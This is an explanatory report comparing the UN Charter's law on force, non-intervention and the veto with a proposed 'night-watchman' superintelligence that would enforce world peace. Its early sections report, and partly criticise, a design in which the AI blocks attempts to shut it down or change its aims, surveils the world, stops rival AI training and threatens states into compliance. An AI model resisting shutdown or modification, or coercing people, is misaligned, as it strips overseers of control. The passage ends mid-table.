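# The UN Charter's rules on force and sovereignty as a model for a minimal world order enforced by AI

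## What is an AI-enforced minimal order, and why compare it with the UN Charter?

An AI-enforced minimal order is a proposed world order in which a very powerful AI system would stop states from attacking or coercing one another and otherwise leave them to run their own affairs. Nobody has built such a system. The idea comes from a debate about what people should do with superintelligence if they learn to make it safely. The notes to Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) describe superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans across every cognitive task. Most of the rules the AI would enforce are in the Charter of the United Nations, a treaty that 50 states signed in San Francisco in June 1945 and that now binds 193.

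### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, posted in autumn 2025, sets out one fairly detailed version of the idea. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the risks of AI. Its author works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and wrote it as a personal view after a week's visit to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The author learned only afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been working out a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name.

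The night-watchman proposal starts from a worry that would remain even if alignment were completely solved. If many groups have access to powerful AI, small ones could commit large-scale bioterrorism. If one state or company pulls far ahead, its rivals may take drastic measures, up to starting a nuclear war, to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. On this view, the world's first priority in either case should be to prevent catastrophes, above all extinction, without making bad values or a bad system of government permanent and so losing much of the value of the long-term future. The leading actor, or a coalition of leading actors, should therefore build a superintelligence with the one narrow job of maintaining world peace.

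The proposal best suits the future its author has in mind, in which several powers, for example the United States and China, are racing towards superintelligence, AI goes from assisting people to surpassing them within a year or two, and developers have basically worked out how to train systems they can trust. In that world, the night watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the two countries that averts an all-out race. The proposal depends most on the assumption about trust, which readers questioned in comments on the post. One asked what would follow if reliable control of a superintelligence turned out to be impossible in principle. The author has no answer for that case and does not claim one, since the proposal is about what to do if alignment succeeds.

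The watchman's central duty is to prevent large-scale aggression and mass-casualty attacks, such as invasions of sovereign states, genocides and the deliberate release of a virus. National authorities would still handle single murders and small disputes. The watchman must monitor the world, but the author wants surveillance to be no more intrusive than the task requires, and expects invasions to be easy to detect in advance and bioterrorists somewhat harder. Other superintelligences pose the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to keep the peace, so it would either stop training runs that might produce one or audit the results. It would also keep improving itself so that others could safely build more capable AI over time. It would block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed in advance.

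In the author's example of enforcement, the watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and tells the Russian government that it has noticed, adding, "You won't succeed, because I'm way more powerful than you." A rational government would then back off. If it did not, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The author expects that the warning would normally be enough, an expectation that depends entirely on the gap in strength. This report calls such a watchman a dominant enforcer, meaning a single actor, whether a state or an AI system, strong enough to impose the rules on every other actor. The post also mentions a weaker watchman for a world in which states refuse to hand over the necessary resources. It would work through diplomacy, as a mediator with very good information.

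The author claims that some version of the scheme could win the support of all the major powers, that it would protect humanity in the short run, and that it would create almost no "lock-in", meaning arrangements that later generations cannot undo. The author bases the last claim on the watchman's limited role. The watchman would not decide how to divide the resources of the universe or whether there should be a world government. It would let states form one if nobody coerced them, and it would leave the harder constitutional questions to people with far better advice than anyone has today. The author concedes that careless drafting could still cause lock-in. A founding document that named the United States and China would preserve their standing into a time when few people might live in either, much as if a treaty that gave the Vatican significant power were still in force.

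Several commenters doubted the claim. One wrote that a global body with a monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and another that the plan amounts to mass disempowerment and is itself a form of lock-in. They have a point. A narrow role limits what the watchman decides, but a system that forbids rivals and resists modification has already determined who holds ultimate control of force in the world. Whether that can be changed depends on the procedure for amending the watchman's duties. The post only sketches this procedure, along with one for disputes and a possible exception for Taiwan.

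### What makes the order minimal

A minimal order is a set of rules between states that forbids aggression and coercion and leaves each state to run its own internal affairs. The name comes from political theory, where the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force and does nothing more. The proposal applies this idea to relations between states, with states in the place of citizens.

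International lawyers had made much the same distinction before Nozick. *Legal Regulation of Resort to International Coercion* (McDougal and Feliciano, 1959) describes two senses of public order. The minimal sense is "community control and prevention of private violence", which McDougal and Feliciano regarded as the first indispensable function of any legal system. The wider sense adds everything else that a community values and the institutions that serve those values. Between states, "private" violence is force that a government uses on its own account, and they came to call its control minimum world public order. They thought that the wider order depends on the minimal one, because people cannot build much while others are free to destroy it. But they thought the minimal order also depends on the wider one, because people who can pursue their aims peacefully are less disposed to violence.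 On that view, a watchman that only suppressed force would leave some of its causes in place.

McDougal and Feliciano also explained why a minimal order cannot simply ban all force. States put pressure on each other almost continuously, so the law has to distinguish the coercion it forbids from the coercion it tolerates. And a world community that cannot protect its members can hardly forbid them to protect themselves, so the ban on attack comes with a right of self-defence. If an AI enforcer could reliably stop every invasion, the community would be able to protect its members, and states would have much less need of that right. The right would probably not vanish, though, since McDougal and Feliciano pointed out that even the most centralised national legal systems allow self-defence in exceptional cases.

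John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave a more philosophical account of minimal rules between states in *The Law of Peoples*. He asked what terms free and equal societies would agree to under fair conditions, given that their views of the world differ even more than those of citizens within a single liberal country. He wrote of "peoples" rather than "states" because he had in mind societies that do not want to enlarge their territory or rule over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* lists his eight principles. The table sets them, in shortened form, beside the Charter.

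| Rawls's principle | Nearest provision in the Charter | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Peoples are free and independent, and others respect this | Article 2(1), sovereign equality; Article 2(4), which protects political independence | Restates the Charter |
| Peoples observe treaties and undertakings | Article 2(2), good faith in meeting Charter obligations; the preamble, on respect for treaties | Restates the Charter |
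| Peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them | Article 2(1) | Restates the Charter |
| Peoples do not intervene in each other's affairs, except over grave violations of human rights | Article 2(7), which keeps the UN itself out of domestic matters, except for enforcement measures | The rule is familiar; the exception goes further |
| Peoples may fight in self-defence and for no other reason | Article 2(4), with self-defence preserved in Article 51 | Restates the Charter |
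| Peoples honour human rights | Article 1(3), which makes promoting human rights a purpose of the UN | Goes further |
| Peoples observe limits on how they fight | None in the Charter's list of principles; the laws of war cover this | Familiar law from outside the Charter |
| Peoples assist others whose conditions prevent a just or decent government | Article 1(3), which makes economic and humanitarian cooperation a purpose of the UN | Goes further |

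Most of the list is ordinary international law, and that is an argument for it. A review of *The Law of Peoples* in the Alberta Law Review argues that societies can accept these principles because they are so unremarkable. The night-watchman post uses similar reasoning to support its hope that rival powers will sign up to a watchman that does little beyond keeping the peace.

Some entries go further than the Charter. Rawls's, for example, allows intervention over how a state treats its own people, though only in extreme cases. He held that a society is immune from coercive intervention, even if it is not a democracy, as long as it secures a short list of core rights, including subsistence, personal security, freedom from slavery and protection of ethnic groups against genocide. He imagined a country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold high office but people of other faiths can practise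 without fear, and argued that liberal societies should treat it as an equal. A society that violates the core rights loses its immunity and may face sanctions or even military intervention.

The night watchman also reaches inside states, and goes further. Stopping a genocide usually means acting against a government on its own territory, and auditing AI training runs means inspecting what companies and ministries do at home. The author adds that the watchman should prevent permanent lock-in in general, including entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism, which would require judging how a state governs its people. Other duties concern conduct between states but are hardly minimal: the watchman should stop premature claims to outer space and prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiation. One commenter objected that most bargaining uses some kind of leverage, and that additions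 like these would drive major powers away. Only the duty to stop invasions clearly fits the definition of a minimal order given above. Preventing extortion may fit, depending on how coercion is defined. The remaining duties address dangers that the author expects from advanced AI itself, and each needs its own justification.

Rawls also warned, following Kant, that a world government would either become a global despotism or face constant fighting by groups that wanted their independence. The night watchman is not meant to be a world state, since it makes no general laws and collects no taxes. But it would have a monopoly on force, the attribute of a state that most worried its critics on LessWrong.

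### Why the Charter is the comparison

The Charter presupposes sovereignty, a state's legal authority to govern its own territory and people without outside direction. It gives the main responsibility for peace to the Security Council, which can order economic sanctions or military action and whose decisions all UN members agree to carry out. The Council has fifteen member states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each permanent member can veto any non-procedural decision by voting against it. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains the veto by the five countries' key roles in founding the UN and the drafters' expectation that they would continue to play important roles in keeping the peace.

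Although the Charter as a whole is broader, with opening articles that also cover human rights, social progress and economic cooperation, its core rules on force, independence and domestic affairs are minimal and close to those a night watchman would start from. No other set of such rules has applied to nearly the whole world for eighty years. Governments have had every incentive in that time to find the gaps in the wording, and the results are documented.

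The United Nations Charter was written for a world without a dominant enforcer. It gives the Security Council no army of its own; under Article 43, members undertake to lend it armed forces through agreements to be negotiated later. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. A permanent member that invades a neighbour can therefore veto action against itself. In the Russia–Poland example, the invader would hold one of the five vetoes, whereas the watchman is meant to act regardless of the invader's consent.

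A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought a closer comparison was the United States acting as world policeman while trying to commit itself to respecting other nations' sovereignty, unless they pose a large risk to others or infringe basic rights. The commenter suggested that an AI might improve on that model by making credible commitments, judging impartially and not exploiting its surveillance powers for other ends. But the commenter doubted how much the first two would help, noting that powerful actors have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could have found people with little stake in the outcome.

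The comparison is worth making because history can help assess that doubt. The Charter's record can show where the rules are unclear, and any enforcer, human or artificial, would need an answer to the cases that have divided governments and lawyers. Another commenter gave examples of such cases, asking what the watchman should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a persecuted minority tries to secede. The record can also show whom enforcers act against, whom they leave alone, and what they do with a mandate. If past failures came mainly from weakness, a stronger enforcer looks attractive. If they came from vague rules, or from great powers that would not accept an adverse judgement, strength alone would leave those problems in place or make them worse.

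The enforcers of the past eighty years were governments, which had to consider their allies, their voters or rivals, and the risk of losing soldiers. An AI system's conduct would instead depend on its training and on its specification, the written statement of what it must, may and must not do. Diplomatic history contains no evidence about whether that training would succeed. It offers only indirect evidence about how states would behave under such a system, because since 1945 they have bargained under a ban on war that they could still break. One reader of the post observed that the option of war as a last resort shapes bargaining between states today, and that if an AI enforcer removed that option, much would depend on what became the last resort instead.

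## What exactly do the Charter's rules forbid?

The Charter bans force in a single 38-word sentence, Article 2(4) (United Nations, *Chapter I*). It requires every member, in its relations with other countries, not to threaten or use force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Governments have argued over nearly every phrase, and anyone writing a specification for an AI enforcer would have to take sides in those arguments.

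Two later texts explain much of what the Charter's rules mean. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) sets out what the Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, took the Charter's basic principles to require. The second text is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In the early 1980s the United States had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, and backed the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court found that most of this broke international law. The United States had stopped taking part in the case and later vetoed enforcement in the Security Council. Lawyers still start from the Court's reasoning when they classify acts of force and pressure.

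### Article 2(4), phrase by phrase

In Article 2(4), "force" means armed force. The delegates at San Francisco rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures, and the 1970 declaration deals with economic pressure separately, under the duty not to intervene. A state can breach the rule without using its own army. The declaration bars it from organising or encouraging armed bands, including mercenaries, to raid another state. It also bars a state from taking part in civil strife or terrorism in another state, or knowingly tolerating preparations for them on its own soil, if those acts involve force. The rule binds only states, so a small group that released a virus on its own initiative would commit terrible crimes without breaching Article 2(4). The night watchman's duty to stop bioterrorists therefore needs a different basis.

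The word "threat" has received much less attention than "force". In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained that a threat is unlawful when carrying it out would be unlawful. It is harder to say what counts as a threat. When Nicaragua complained about American military manoeuvres near its borders, the Court was not satisfied that these amounted to a threat "in the circumstances in which they were held". It did not say which circumstances would have made them one. An enforcer that has to act before an invasion begins would mostly face such unclear cases, where massed troops may be an exercise, a bluff or preparation for an attack. In the example of an attack on Poland, the watchman's own warning to Moscow would also be a threat of force, and it would be lawful only if using that force would be lawful.

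The Charter bans only force that states use "in their international relations", so it does not cover force inside a single state. A government that shells its own cities may violate other rules, but neither it nor the rebels who fight it violate this one. The ban is difficult to apply when the parties disagree about whether they are one state or two. The 1970 declaration covers some of these cases by extending the ban to force that violates armistice lines and other lines of demarcation that a state has agreed to or must otherwise respect, such as the line that divides Korea. Taiwan is a harder case because Beijing regards the island as part of China. On that premise, Chinese police who crossed the strait to make arrests would not be acting in international relations.

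The words "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state" do not permit a quick raid that takes no land and topples no government, though they might seem to when read alone. Britain made an argument of this kind in the 1940s, after its navy had swept Albanian waters for mines to use as evidence in court. The Court rejected it in 1949 because such a right of intervention "would be reserved for the most powerful States" and could easily pervert international justice. It repeated these reasons in the Nicaragua judgment, where it also treated the mining of ports as forbidden force without asking whether Washington wanted any territory. The 1970 declaration also rules out armed reprisals and the use of force to settle border disputes, so even a state that sincerely believes a province is its own may not take it back by force.

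Governments still test the limits of this phrase. On 3 January 2026, American forces struck Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and took them to New York to face narco-terrorism charges. The US government called it a law enforcement operation. In *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition*, Alexianu (2026) finds no plausible basis in international law for that label and regards the operation as a plain breach of the ban on force.

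Article 2(4) ends by forbidding force "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". Most lawyers read this clause as a catch-all that closes any gaps left by the earlier words. A minority read it as possibly allowing force that serves the UN's purposes, for instance by stopping a massacre. An AI system given only the text of Article 2(4) could defend either reading.

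### A ban that does not depend on the Charter

The Court reached its findings on Nicaragua without applying the Charter. The United States had accepted the Court's authority except over certain disputes arising under multilateral treaties, such as the Charter. It argued that this exception left Nicaragua without a case. The Court answered that the Charter's prohibition on force also exists in customary international law, the general practices that states follow because they accept them as law.

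The International Court of Justice gave several reasons for treating the Charter's rules and customary law as separate. A state may suspend a treaty when the other side breaks an essential part of it, but an identical customary rule continues to bind both sides. Article 51 also refers to an "inherent" right of self-defence, which only makes sense if that right already existed outside the treaty. And the Charter does not define an armed attack or require a response to be proportionate, so the definition and the requirement have to come from custom.

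The Court held that the customary ban on force does not depend on the Charter's arrangements for collective security, or on the armed forces that states were to provide under Article 43. States wrote the ban and the enforcement machinery into the same document in 1945. They never concluded the Article 43 agreements, but the ban still binds them. An AI enforcer would therefore fill a gap in the enforcement of a rule that already exists.

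A customary rule can also survive violations. The Court asked whether states generally follow the rule and treat departures from it as breaches, and it added that a government which defends its conduct by claiming an exception confirms the rule. Alexianu applies this test to the Maduro operation. One compilation counted 119 critical reactions, 25 supportive ones and 46 mixed or neutral ones, from states and some international organisations. None of the supporters argued that the operation was lawful, and the United States did not try to justify it under the Charter in its official statement to the Security Council. Alexianu concludes that the content of the rule is unchanged, but worries about its practical force when a powerful state no longer makes a legal argument. That seems right, since the Court assumed that violators would at least offer excuses.

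Customary international law changes when a state claims a new right and enough other states accept the claim. International law has therefore developed partly through states breaking a rule and then persuading others to accept the change. If an enforcer blocked every breach, states could change the rules only by explicit agreement.

### Non-intervention

People often confuse two rules against interfering in a state's internal affairs. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to peace. The rule of non-intervention bars states from coercing one another in matters that each is entitled to decide freely. The Charter does not state this second rule explicitly. The International Court of Justice found it in customary law, as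 a consequence of the sovereign equality of states.

An AI enforcer operated by the UN would come under Article 2(7), including its exception for enforcement. If the United States or a coalition operated it instead, it would come under the customary rule, which has no such exception.

The 1970 declaration states the customary rule that no state may intervene "for any reason whatever" in another's internal or external affairs, or use economic, political or other measures to coerce it into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. A 1965 declaration had used nearly the same words, but its text, as reproduced by UN Documents, forbids coercion to subordinate another state's rights "or" to secure advantages from it. The 1970 text replaced "or" with "and", which on its face narrows the rule. The United States had called the 1965 text a statement of political intention, not law. It made no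 comparable statement in 1970, and the Court counted that as evidence that the United States had accepted the principle.

In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that prohibited intervention has two elements. The outside pressure must concern a matter that the state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy, and it must be coercive, because coercion "forms the very essence of" a prohibited intervention. Criticism, persuasion and hard bargaining are therefore lawful, even on the most sensitive domestic subjects. The Court also found no general right to help an opposition movement whose cause seemed especially worthy. It observed that hardly anything would remain of the principle of non-intervention if outsiders could intervene at the request of a government's opponents as well as at the request of the government.

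The rules protect a wide range of a state's choices. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was becoming a totalitarian communist dictatorship, allying itself with the wrong countries and building up too large an army. The Court held that none of this could justify the American actions. Customary law does not prescribe an ideology, and it sets no limit on a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. By the same reasoning, a watchman that audited AI training runs inside a country would need that country's agreement.

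The Court saw no obstacle to a government binding itself by treaty even on a subject as domestic as free elections, though it decided that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. The protected domain therefore has no fixed boundary, since a state can consent to remove matters from its own. But neither a broken promise about elections nor human rights violations would have entitled the United States to use force, and the Court said force was not the appropriate way to monitor or prevent such violations.

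### Sorting five acts

Suppose a state in a dispute with its neighbour considers five ways of putting pressure on it. The table sorts them by the law as the Court explained it. An armed attack is force grave enough to give the victim a right of self-defence.

| Act | Classification | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sending troops across the border | Use of force, and usually an armed attack | This is the plainest case, though a "mere frontier incident" is too small to be an armed attack |
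| Blockading the neighbour's ports | Use of force | The Court had no blockade before it, but it classed the mining of ports as force, and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists blockades |
| Arming and training rebels | Use of force and unlawful intervention, but not an armed attack | Weapons and training involve force against the neighbour; supplying them is still less grave than sending fighters |
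| Funding rebels | Unlawful intervention, but not force | Money alone is not force, but backing an armed group that wants to overthrow a government, in order to coerce that government, is intervention |
| Imposing a trade embargo | Neither | A state may stop trading with another unless it has promised to continue |

Refworld's *Definition of Aggression*, the UN refugee agency's copy of the 1974 text, lists blockade as an act of aggression. The list is open-ended, and governments wrote the definition partly to guide the Security Council. The same text, the UN General Assembly's *Definition of aggression*, also covers sending armed bands whose violence is as grave as the other listed acts, and a state's "substantial involvement therein".

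The Court accepted this passage on armed bands as customary law and distinguished sending fighters from supplying them. The United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, a note on how the text came about, records that armed bands were among the hardest subjects in the negotiations. Governments agreed only after narrowing earlier proposals so that the text covered sending such groups but not organising or supporting them. An AI enforcer would therefore inherit a threshold that governments reached by compromise, and several of them attached their own interpretations when they adopted it.

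The threshold determines who may respond. When a state suffers an armed attack, others may use force to help it if it asks them to. The Court held that states have no right of collective armed response to anything less. If Nicaragua had armed rebels in El Salvador, as Washington alleged, El Salvador could have taken proportionate countermeasures, but the United States could not have used force on its behalf. A night watchman would be an outsider to nearly every dispute, so under the present rules it could not use force against a state merely for arming its neighbour's rebels unless the Security Council authorised it. Even destroying an aggressor's weapons without hurting anyone would be a use of force that needed a legal basis.

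The embargo is the oddest entry because it was unlawful in the actual case. Nicaragua and the United States had a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce that gave each country's ships access to the other's ports and required a year's notice to terminate. The United States imposed a general embargo on 1 May 1985 and gave notice the same day. The Court found that the embargo breached the treaty, but that the earlier 90 per cent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota and the end of economic aid did not. Without the treaty, the embargo would apparently have been lawful too.

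These classifications depend on the means a state uses and hardly at all on the damage it does. An embargo by a country's main customer can do more harm than a small payment to rebels, yet the law prohibits only the payment. A blockade and an embargo can both halt trade, but they are at opposite ends of the table. An AI told to prevent coercion in the everyday sense would wrongly treat embargoes as forbidden.

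The judgment is also least helpful on economic pressure. The 1970 declaration expressly mentions economic measures that coerce a state, and Nicaragua argued that the embargo, the quota and the lost aid amounted to such coercion. The Court replied in one sentence that it was "unable to regard" them as a breach of non-intervention. It gave no threshold, so nobody can say with confidence how heavy economic pressure must be, or what a state must be using it to demand, before it is unlawful. The night-watchman post gives its watchman the job of preventing extortion in negotiations between states, which would require such a threshold.

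### Which rules are peremptory?

States can agree to set aside most rules of international law in their dealings with each other. Two governments may, for example, agree to treat each other's ships or citizens differently than the general rule requires, and the agreement then takes priority between them. A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule of general international law that states cannot set aside by agreement.

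Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises as a norm "from which no derogation is permitted", and that only a later norm of the same rank can modify. A treaty is void under Article 53 if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. If a new peremptory norm emerges later, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates under Article 64.

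*Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is the fullest recent statement of this law. It repeats the Vienna definition and explains how to apply it. A norm needs acceptance as peremptory from a very large and representative majority of states, not from all of them. A state that persistently objects while an ordinary customary rule is forming can stay exempt from it, but no state can escape a peremptory norm by objecting. A binding resolution of an international organisation also cannot create a duty to violate a peremptory norm.

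An annex to the Commission's conclusions lists eight examples of peremptory norms: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture; the basic rules of humanitarian law, which govern conduct in war; and the right of self-determination. The list has less authority than it appears to, because the Commission collected norms it had called peremptory in earlier work and did not test them against its own criteria. The Commission also describes the list as incomplete. States responded cautiously to the conclusions. A 2023 draft resolution in the General Assembly's legal committee "takes note" of them and of the range of comments governments had made. According to the United Nations, Hungary's representative had said in an earlier debate that the conclusions give clear steps for identifying peremptory norms but no guidance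 on reviewing them.

The first item on the list is "the prohibition of aggression", which is narrower than Article 2(4). Arming rebels breaches Article 2(4), and a minor border clash may too, but neither is necessarily aggression. In 1966 the International Law Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force as a whole "a conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule, but by 2001 it was writing about aggression instead. The Court quoted the 1966 statement in its Nicaragua judgment and noted that both parties had relied on similar views. It did so to confirm that the ban on force was customary law, and did not rule that every part of the ban is peremptory.

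Supporters of the narrower version can point out that the ban on force is hard to treat as allowing no derogation when it has exceptions and a state can effectively waive it by inviting foreign troops in. A possible answer is that the exceptions are part of the norm, which forbids only force that lacks consent, Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. But then the exceptions may become as hard to change as the ban. Alexianu reports that scholars still debate whether self-defence is itself peremptory. Confining peremptory status to the ban on aggression avoids much of this difficulty, but gives weaker protection against lesser uses of force.

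The dispute makes no difference for a full-scale invasion. Herbert notes that Russia's war in Ukraine amounts to aggression, so the question of whether the ban on lesser force is also peremptory does not arise, and refers readers to a 2021 article by Katie Johnston for that debate. The dispute would matter more for a treaty that set up an AI enforcer. If all of Article 2(4) is peremptory, such a treaty could authorise force against its own members only where their consent or another exception takes the action outside the ban. If only the ban on aggression is peremptory, members have more freedom to agree on lesser forcible measures among themselves. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent, since it gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. On either view, a treaty between the United States and China could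 not authorise aggression against a third country.

### What peremptory status adds

Besides making conflicting treaties void, peremptory status changes what happens after a breach. Articles 40 and 41 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility cover serious (gross or systematic) breaches of peremptory norms, and the 2022 conclusions repeat their content. All states must cooperate to end such a breach by lawful means, and they must not recognise the situation it created as lawful or help to maintain it. Any state, not only the victim, may hold the violator responsible, and the violator cannot rely on necessity or the other defences that sometimes excuse breaches of other rules.

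Non-recognition is the most concrete of these duties. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and seized aircraft belonging to Kuwait Airways, Britain's House of Lords refused to give legal validity to acts that resulted from the invasion. The 1970 declaration bars states from recognising territorial gains from any threat or use of force, even one that falls short of aggression or a serious breach. A treaty among American states contained a similar obligation in 1933, before the Charter existed. Whether non-recognition discourages conquest is an empirical question.

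Peremptory status does not give a rule an enforcer. In its 1971 advisory opinion on South Africa's occupation of Namibia, the International Court of Justice observed that calling a situation illegal does not by itself end it. The International Law Commission stresses that states must act "through lawful means", so one state's breach of a fundamental norm does not permit others to break the law in response. The Commission prefers cooperation through the UN, although groups of states may also act together outside it. If an international organisation has discretion to act, its members have a duty to work towards using that discretion to end the breach, but the Commission's conclusions set up no body that could make them do so. The Court has also held that it cannot hear a case merely because the case concerns a peremptory norm, so the accused state must have accepted its jurisdiction in some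 other way.

### Territorial integrity and self-determination

A minimal order has to protect existing states, but the Commission's list also includes the right of self-determination, which can divide them. The 1970 declaration contains both principles. Under it, all peoples may freely determine their political status, whether by forming an independent state, joining or associating with another, or choosing some other status. States must not use force to deny them this right. A people that resists such force may seek and receive outside support, though governments have never agreed on whether that support may include weapons.

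The UN General Assembly then added that nothing in the principle authorises anyone to break up a sovereign state that respects equal rights and self-determination and so has a government representing everyone who belongs to the territory, whatever their race, creed or colour. For colonies, self-determination rarely conflicts with territorial integrity, because the declaration gives a colony a status separate from the territory of the state that administers it. Elsewhere the limit is ambiguous. Some lawyers infer that a government which excludes part of its population loses this protection, so a persecuted minority may secede as a last resort. Others reply that a condition in a clause protecting states cannot create a right to secede. The declaration does not define a "people", and the Nicaragua judgment expressly did not address decolonisation.

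States also invoke self-determination when it suits them. In February 2022 Russia recognised two regions of eastern Ukraine as independent, just before it invaded. The General Assembly deplored that decision as a violation of Ukraine's territorial integrity. Few governments found the case difficult, because Russian forces had clearly been involved in the separatist regions for years. A case is harder when a minority really is persecuted, the independence movement is local, and a neighbour sends weapons across the border. The neighbour is using force, on the Court's general reasoning. But if the minority is a people whose government is denying its rights by force, the neighbour may claim to be giving support that the 1970 declaration allows.

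The Commission's list does not settle such a case, because the order of the eight norms implies no ranking. An enforcer that always protected existing borders would do nothing while a government crushed the minority, and might even disarm people who came to the minority's aid. An enforcer that made exceptions would have to decide which groups are peoples and which governments represent everyone they rule. Those are judgements about internal affairs, which a minimal order was supposed to leave alone.

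## Who decides that a rule was broken, and against whom is it enforced?

The Charter leaves the response to an invasion to the Security Council, a committee of governments that can act without waiting for a judge to rule that anyone has broken Article 2(4). An AI enforcer would take over both deciding whether to act and supplying the force to do it.

### How a complaint moves through the Council

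Any UN member may bring a complaint to the Security Council, for example that a neighbour's troops have crossed its border. Nine of the Council's fifteen members can put the complaint on the agenda, and nobody can veto that vote because it is procedural. Members may still dispute what counts as procedural, and permanent members have sometimes used a veto to settle that dispute in their own favour. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls this the "double veto".

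Under Article 39, the Council then decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It does not have to decide whether anyone has broken the law. A small raid can breach Article 2(4) without endangering peace more widely, and a civil war can threaten the peace although no state has used force against another. The Charter defines none of the three terms, and the Council has rarely used the stronger two. It has found a breach of the peace in only four conflicts: Korea in 1950, the Falkland Islands in 1982, the war between Iran and Iraq in 1987, and Kuwait in 1990. The drafters of an AI enforcer's specification would have to choose whether it acts on breaches of Article 2(4) or on the dangers to peace listed in Article 39. An enforcer that acted on every breach of Article 2(4) would intervene between states more often than the Council ever has, but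 would have no grounds to intervene in civil wars.

Once the Council has made one of these findings, it can order binding measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. The Council imposed sanctions on only two countries during the Cold War, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work. If the Council thinks sanctions have failed or would fail, it can turn to force under Article 42.

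States were to supply the troops under Article 43 agreements, but they never concluded any. A committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff tried to work out the terms, but by April 1947 it had agreed on only 25 of 41 draft articles. For example, the Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equal forces, while the United States wanted contributions that suited each country's strengths.

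The Council has instead authorised willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". Those states provide, pay for and command the troops. An invader therefore faces force authorised by the Council only if at least nine members vote for it, no permanent member votes against it, and some government with a capable army is willing to fight. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain.

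### Why five states are exempt

The veto lets any of the five permanent members block enforcement against itself, or against any state it chooses to protect, at every stage of this procedure. Each can also keep this power indefinitely, because amending the Charter requires ratification by all five.

The founders had a serious reason for the exemption. At San Francisco the four governments that sponsored the conference, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, said in a joint statement on voting that the permanent members could not be expected to take on so serious a duty "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". If a majority could order enforcement against a great power, the UN might start another world war, which it was founded to prevent. The founders also had in mind the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, which the United States never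 joined and where any council member could block a decision. Limiting the veto to five countries looked like an improvement on that, and a way to keep the strongest states in the organisation.

Smaller states objected that the veto contradicted the sovereign equality the Charter proclaimed, and that naming permanent members would entrench the 1945 balance of power even after the actual balance had changed. They fought hardest against extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft, and the great powers got the veto they wanted.

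The objection about peaceful settlement still seems right. The veto lets a great power block not only military action against itself but also a criticism, an inquiry or an arms embargo directed at a small ally. The danger of a world war is a good argument for the first power but a poor one for the rest, since none of those measures would oblige anyone to fight a great power.

The Charter places one modest limit on the veto, requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but this rule soon fell into disuse. Security Council Report notes that governments complied in eight cases between 1946 and 1951, but the legal scholar Enrico Milano found 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In a rare later case of compliance, Argentina sat out the 1960 vote on Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. Members have never settled what separates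 a "dispute" from a "situation", and they often leave it unclear which chapter of the Charter a resolution falls under. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution about the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member invoked the rule, perhaps because the other permanent members were thinking of their own future disputes.

The night-watchman proposal offers an answer to the founders' main argument. If an AI system could disarm any state without a war, exempting the strongest states would not be necessary to avoid one. But the great powers also made the exemption a condition of joining, and they would have to agree to build the watchman too. They would probably ask for a similar exemption in its specification.

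### Whom the veto has protected

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives the totals up to 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946 to 7 April 2026 | Of these, against new UN members | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
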